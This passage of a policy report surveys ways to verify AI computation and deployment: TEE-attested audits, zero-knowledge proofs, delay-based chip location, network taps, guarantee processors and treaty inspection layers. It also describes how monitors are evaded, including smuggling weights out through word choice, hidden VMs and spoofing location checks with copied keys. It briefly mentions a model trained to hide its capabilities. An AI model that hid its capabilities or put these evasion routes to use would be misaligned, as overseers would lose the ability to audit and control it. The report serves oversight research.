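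Rinberg and colleagues, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the same approach against intruders who smuggle weights out in a model's answers. The intruder does this by choosing between equally plausible words, so a verifier that knows which words the model should have chosen leaves the intruder very little freedom. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the amount an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise have been, making the theft more than 200 times slower. The false-alarm rate was 0.01%. If the same factor applied to the 190-day theft in the earlier egress example, that theft would take about a century.

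Even so, a million honest checks would produce about 100 false alarms, so an operator would need a way to investigate them without much effort. Badash and colleagues object more basically that methods like TOPLOC assume honest rounding differences are small enough to ignore. Nobody has proved that a clever operator can't do harm within those differences. This seems a minor worry for a customer who suspects that a provider is serving a cheaper model, because an operator that cheats to save money has to cheat on a lot of answers.

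### Testing a model that the auditor can't see

Repeating work requires a trusted copy of the model. In an attested evaluation, the auditor instead relies on a TEE on hardware that may belong to someone else. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues (2025), describes the method and a prototype that tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer and the auditor first agree on the test code. After each has checked the machine's attestation, the developer sends encrypted weights and the auditor sends encrypted questions. The TEE runs the test and releases a signed result that includes hashes of the code, model and questions. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

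The result shows that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the developer serves that model to the public. To check that, users or inspectors have to find the same model hash in the attestation of the servers that answer real questions. Gloria Z warns that the hash has to cover everything that matters. If it leaves out how the parts of the model fit together, for example, two models that behave quite differently could share a hash. Settings that the measurement omits could also switch off a safety filter without making the attestation fail.

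A good score also has limited value if a developer has taught the model to hide what it can do. Choi and colleagues saw this as a reason to verify the training data as well, because an auditor who knows what a model was trained on has a better idea of what to test for.

Because TEEs can be attacked physically, an attested evaluation is much more convincing if the auditor or a neutral party houses the machine than if the developer does. Gloria Z notes that research on these methods has used small models on ordinary processors, so nobody yet knows how well the methods would work for a frontier model spread over many GPUs.

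### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, verifiers would not have to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that the output came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the weights. Physically opening the server doesn't help a developer cheat, because the proof's security is mathematical.

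The problem is that the proofs take a long time to produce. The first two figures below come from Srivastava and colleagues' survey of earlier work, and the third comes from *zkLLM* by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024).

| Computation | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|
| An image model classifies 20 images (2021) | More than 8 minutes |
| One training step for a small image model, on 16 images (2024) | 22 minutes |
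| One pass through a language model with 13 billion weights (2024) | Under 15 minutes |

An ordinary GPU does the last of these in about a second or less, so proving it takes roughly a thousand times as long. Newer proof systems are probably faster, but models have also grown. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a model with 400 billion weights would take nearly eight hours. An operator could do that for a few disputed answers but not for every question from the public.

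Training is far harder to prove. At 22 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as Gensyn's would take about three and a half years. That rate is for steps of just 16 images, whereas each of Gensyn's steps covered 4.7 million tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that a treaty would need most and that are furthest from ready.

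For the next few years, a verifier who wants to check a large model without seeing it will mostly have to trust some hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs could still be useful for small parts of the work. For example, Gloria Z suggests one that would let a user prove their age to an AI service without revealing who they are.

### Running the monitor inside the protected machine

Gloria Z argues that confidential computing and monitoring can coexist if the monitor runs inside the TEE, next to the model. Every prompt passes through a safety filter inside the TEE. The software logs which model ran and how much computation it used, and regularly adds summaries to a public record that nobody can change without detection. If the filter flags a conversation, the text goes to a second private system, which decides what to do, so no employee or official has to read ordinary conversations.

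An auditor would check the software's code once and its attestation regularly, much as an Apple device checks a Private Cloud Compute server. Companies that sell private AI services already need reproducible software and public logs to convince their customers. Gloria Z hopes regulators could build on that work instead of forcing companies to start from nothing. This seems the most promising part of the proposal, because verification schemes that only cost companies money tend not to be implemented.

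A company that sells private chat gains little from also protecting its system against a government that controls the servers. Gloria Z thinks the hardest problem is that chip makers control the attestation keys, and favours open chip designs that rival countries could inspect. Some open security components already exist, but the factories and supply chains are still largely closed to outsiders.

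Users would also have to accept the filter itself. A TEE can show which rules the monitor applies, but a government could order bad rules, and the machine would enforce them just as reliably. Publishing the code would at least let people see the rules.

### Computation that nobody declared

All of these checks start with a declaration or an attested machine, so they miss any work the developer leaves out. The hidden work could even run on the same server. Gloria Z points out that a hypervisor can start a second virtual machine that the monitored one cannot detect.

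Repeating declared work cannot reveal computation that was never declared, and even a small omission can be enough to reach a treaty limit. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs declares 99% of its computation and secretly uses the other 1%. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations per second, the hidden share reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days, or 290 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a treaty with a strict limit of 10^24 FLOP.

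Shavit's scheme comes closest to closing this gap, because inspectors start from a chip and ask the developer to account for what they find on it. But inspectors can only pick chips they know about, and the chip's firmware must have saved the weights. When Shavit wrote in 2023, chip makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments may not be able to find them all.

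## Checks that do not depend on the operator's word

If two rival governments agreed to limit large training runs, each would have to check work inside the other's territory. The host government could order the cloud provider, its customers and a local chip maker to tell the same lie, so comparing their accounts would prove little. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme for this case. They think it could eventually work, but expect that a state could evade the technical parts until research is much further along.

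### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four parts:

- confirming that declared work took place as described
- confirming that this work followed the rules
- ruling out undeclared large-scale work in known data centres
- ruling out hidden data centres, and scattered chips that could do the same job

An operator who wants to cheat needs only one weak spot. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre. The scheme therefore has six layers, and each should cover all four parts using its own methods.

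| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | What helps to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The operator has the chips, and fixing a flaw may mean replacing them | Separate devices that inspectors can secure and replace |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Taps outside a server miss the work inside it | Repeating parts of the declared work |
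| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings | Large margins of error | Chip records and network samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | Technical checks that need no informant |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Some people lie well | The same technical checks |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Evidence that both sides collect openly |

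A power meter can show roughly how much computing took place, but not whether the declared training run was genuine, so inspectors would also repeat parts of the run. They would track chips from the factory onwards, because signed records from known chips do not cover chips in a secret building.

The human layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wants to tamper with thousands of chips needs technicians who might reveal it. In a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer could then point out a training run that was missing from the declarations. Developing a model can involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could give the secret work to a few closely watched people, and AI systems that write code will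 let such small teams do more.

If three independent layers each missed a fifth of violations, only 0.8% would escape all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply can attack several layers at once.

### What inspectors can do without new technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers most of the technology years away, but argues that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because few factories make advanced chips and developers can spread training over many small sites.

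The operator would then list all the work its chips did, and the inspectors would check part of the list. The operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. If the outside link carried 10 megabits per second, sending the 800 gigabytes of adjustments from one training step of a 400-billion-weight model would take more than a week. A method that exchanges 500 times less data would still take an average of about 21 minutes per step. The same link could carry about 310,000 tokens of text a second, so the chips could still serve a chatbot.

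A bandwidth limit would work better for enforcing a high cap on training compute than a low one, because 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 229 days without using the outside link. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate large-scale computing.

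Inspectors can be deceived, too. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of company staff in advance and to test whether the equipment works. Since serial numbers can be forged, they also suggest verifying a running chip's identity cryptographically.

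Another proposal would require owners to send back randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. The burden would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

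A chip can also help prove where it is. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures the round-trip time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server:

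Greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

An operator can make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light. It can, however, switch from fibre to radio, which would make the signal about one and a half times as fast and raise the limit in this example to about 1,500 km. If the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, the operator can also mislead it by using private fibre, because a direct line is faster than the usual route. A cautious verifier would therefore calculate the limit from the speed of light in a vacuum.

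Reply time is good evidence of a chip's location only when the reply is quick. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km over fibre, or 600 km over the fastest possible link, so it isn't in China. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or it could be near the server with delay added. An agreement would therefore have to make the operator responsible for producing quick replies, and provide for sending inspectors when it doesn't.

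The check locates the chip's key and assumes that the key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this assumption the main security problem. Somebody who copied the key could put it in a cheap computer near the landmark while the chip trained a model elsewhere. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors, so a treaty inspector would want better protection than ordinary chips offer. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

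Delay checks are cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 each, $12.5 million would buy only about 420 H100s. A basic version already exists for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year. But it can't detect a diversion during shipping, because chips can't respond while they are in transit.

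### NVIDIA's requirement and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reported that the software can track the location of chips for US government audits. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

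The announcement came during a dispute over chip smuggling. A week earlier, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

NVIDIA's requirement should make it harder to move chips secretly, but it is only a condition that a seller sets for some of its customers. It would be of little use in a treaty between the US and China, because an American company supplies the software. It also can't reveal who is renting a chip that stays where it should.

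The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. As of 4 December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If inventory monitoring alone is enough, a company might be able to comply with software that relies on the owner's records, which would be much weaker evidence than a signed reply within a few milliseconds.

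### Network taps and neutral clusters

A chip's location doesn't show what it computes, but a network tap could provide some evidence by copying data that passes between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues propose recording only random samples, because recording everything on a connection of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a 1-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The samples would include the kernels that the GPUs run. Inspectors would rerun some of these kernels on separate chips that both sides trust, to confirm what the kernels do. They would then check whether all the samples fit the declared work.

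Nobody has solved that last step. The taps are also hard to fit. Chips inside a server exchange data at around a terabyte per second over proprietary connections such as NVLink, so tapping them would require redesigned hardware. A tap between servers is easier to build but misses the traffic inside each one. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to share the keys. Encryption between GPUs, which protects a customer from its provider, would therefore hinder inspectors.

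The inspected country may suspect that the taps are spying devices, and the inspectors may suspect that the operator has altered them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple, published design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample. The inspected country would limit what data leaves each tap, and the inspectors would put each device in an enclosure that shows tampering.

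A neutral cluster, where inspectors repeat declared work, needs a similar division of control. The inspectors supply, guard and run the computers in an inner room. The inspected country controls the space around that room, where it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and let out only agreed results, such as "pass" or "fail".

The inspectors may still need chips of the same type as the operator's, and those chips could contain a backdoor. Running the same code on different hardware would help expose it. Imitating the suspect chip on trusted hardware would be safer, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much, so it is practical only for tiny samples.

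A neutral cluster looks more achievable than network taps at every data centre, because it needs relatively few machines and mostly familiar security measures. But Scher and Thiergart still call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Operation counters and guarantee processors

A counter in the chip could measure computation directly, so inspectors wouldn't have to infer it from power use or network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs.

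| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | The H100 already counts operations and memory traffic | Cheapest | Engineers made the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them |
| Thousands of small security blocks | Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and stops part of the chip when it runs out | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | Each tiny block has little room for defences against physical attack |
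| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure checks what enters and leaves the AI chip | Designers can concentrate the defences in one place | One successful attack could defeat it |

The blocks would take up little of the chip. If each block had 40,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Besides counting, a guarantee processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or stop the chip from connecting to unapproved chips. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it could erase the keys or permanently disable the chip. The processor's proposers recommend open-source security components, which outsiders could inspect.

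Baker and colleagues favour existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for treaties. They also trust separate devices more than security features inside AI chips. Chip makers have strong incentives to put speed before security, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. A separate device can be slower and simpler, which makes it easier to secure.

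### How long the hardware might take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level, depending on the version.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by signal delay |
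| Needs research and development | Operation counters, proof of training, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed cryptographic approvals |

Many of the mechanisms a treaty would need most are in the third row, though physical inspection is an important exception. The ratings are one author's reading of the published research, so secret government or company projects may be further ahead.

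The paper cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy. If work began at the end of 2026, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing has spread to more countries by about 2032, and governments can no longer require every important manufacturer to add the mechanisms.

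Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic, estimating in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. This approach would avoid most of the four-year wait for new chips, but the estimate assumes that the work gets started. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no version that anyone had manufactured or tested against physical attacks.

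Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about one year for delay checks is compatible with both, because those checks mainly need new firmware and some servers. A government that wants evidence soon should probably start with delay checks and inspections while funding research on the rest. Little money had gone into that research by 2025. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware research in 2025.

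### Testing a GPU with ordinary software

Some evidence doesn't require trusted hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that a tenant can run on a rented GPU without the provider's help. A GPU has many processing units, and the time it takes to fetch data varies slightly depending on which unit fetches it and from which part of the memory. The test measures these times and builds a map from them that serves as the chip's fingerprint.

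On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the typical measurement varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The test also revealed the type of chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and fetching data from the other piece took 30 cycles longer. The older V100 has a single memory area, so a provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would find it hard to hide the difference.

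The evidence that the test can recognise an individual chip is weaker. The test told two GPUs apart perfectly, but they were different models. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model also differ.

They also combine the map with delay measurements. Measurements from 168 points on the internet placed the rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They argue that a provider can't cheat by answering from a computer elsewhere, because that computer couldn't reproduce the GPU's map. This claim seems too strong, because the delay test measures the connection to the host machine, while a full map takes about 2.5 seconds. A computer in the right city could answer the delay test itself and fetch a genuine map from a GPU in another country.

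Monfared and colleagues, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use timing to detect whether a GPU is busy. A verifier sends it puzzles containing fresh random numbers, checks the answers and compares the average time with a limit. If a puzzle takes one second on an idle chip and a hidden job uses half the chip's capacity, the answer should take about two seconds. Each kind of puzzle tests a different part of the chip:

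- searching through many possible inputs, which occupies many processing units at once
- a calculation whose steps can't run in parallel
- multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI
- hashing data that should be in the GPU's own memory, which takes longer if somebody has moved the data elsewhere

An inspector could use such puzzles on chips that an operator claims are idle. But an operator with a spare GPU of the same type could solve the puzzles on it while the supposedly idle one trained a model. The puzzles also use power and time that paying customers might want.

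### Objections and replies

Every device that helps an inspector also gives attackers another target. A tap might leak a company's secrets, and someone who broke into a licensing system might be able to shut down a country's AI chips. Joint designs, random teardowns and physical limits on communication work well for a simple sensor with no internet connection, but are less reassuring for a guarantee processor that takes instructions from outside.

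Remote control of chips also threatens sovereignty. In one licensing proposal, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so whoever issues the licences can cripple another country's computing. US companies and their allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and many governments would refuse to give them that power. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone can switch chips off, but nobody has worked out the details.

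Baker and colleagues offer a better answer, in which the inspected country issues its own licences from a few known chips while inspectors monitor the requests. The inspectors could then see which chips were running but couldn't stop them. Delay checks don't need an off-switch either, and can reveal only a chip's general location.

A government could also misuse chip registries and monitoring at home, for example to suppress research it dislikes or protect established companies from competition. Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to organisations that use thousands of AI chips for months, which today would exempt most universities and small companies. But as training becomes more efficient, the same number of chips will be enough to train more capable models, and governments will want to lower the threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can hold back a given capability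 forever, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

Chips already in use are a more immediate problem. By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could add sensors, some taps and perhaps guarantee processors to existing machines for much less, but only where inspectors know the machines exist. A new registry can cover every chip that leaves a factory from now on, but for older chips, inspectors would have to piece together sales records and rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.
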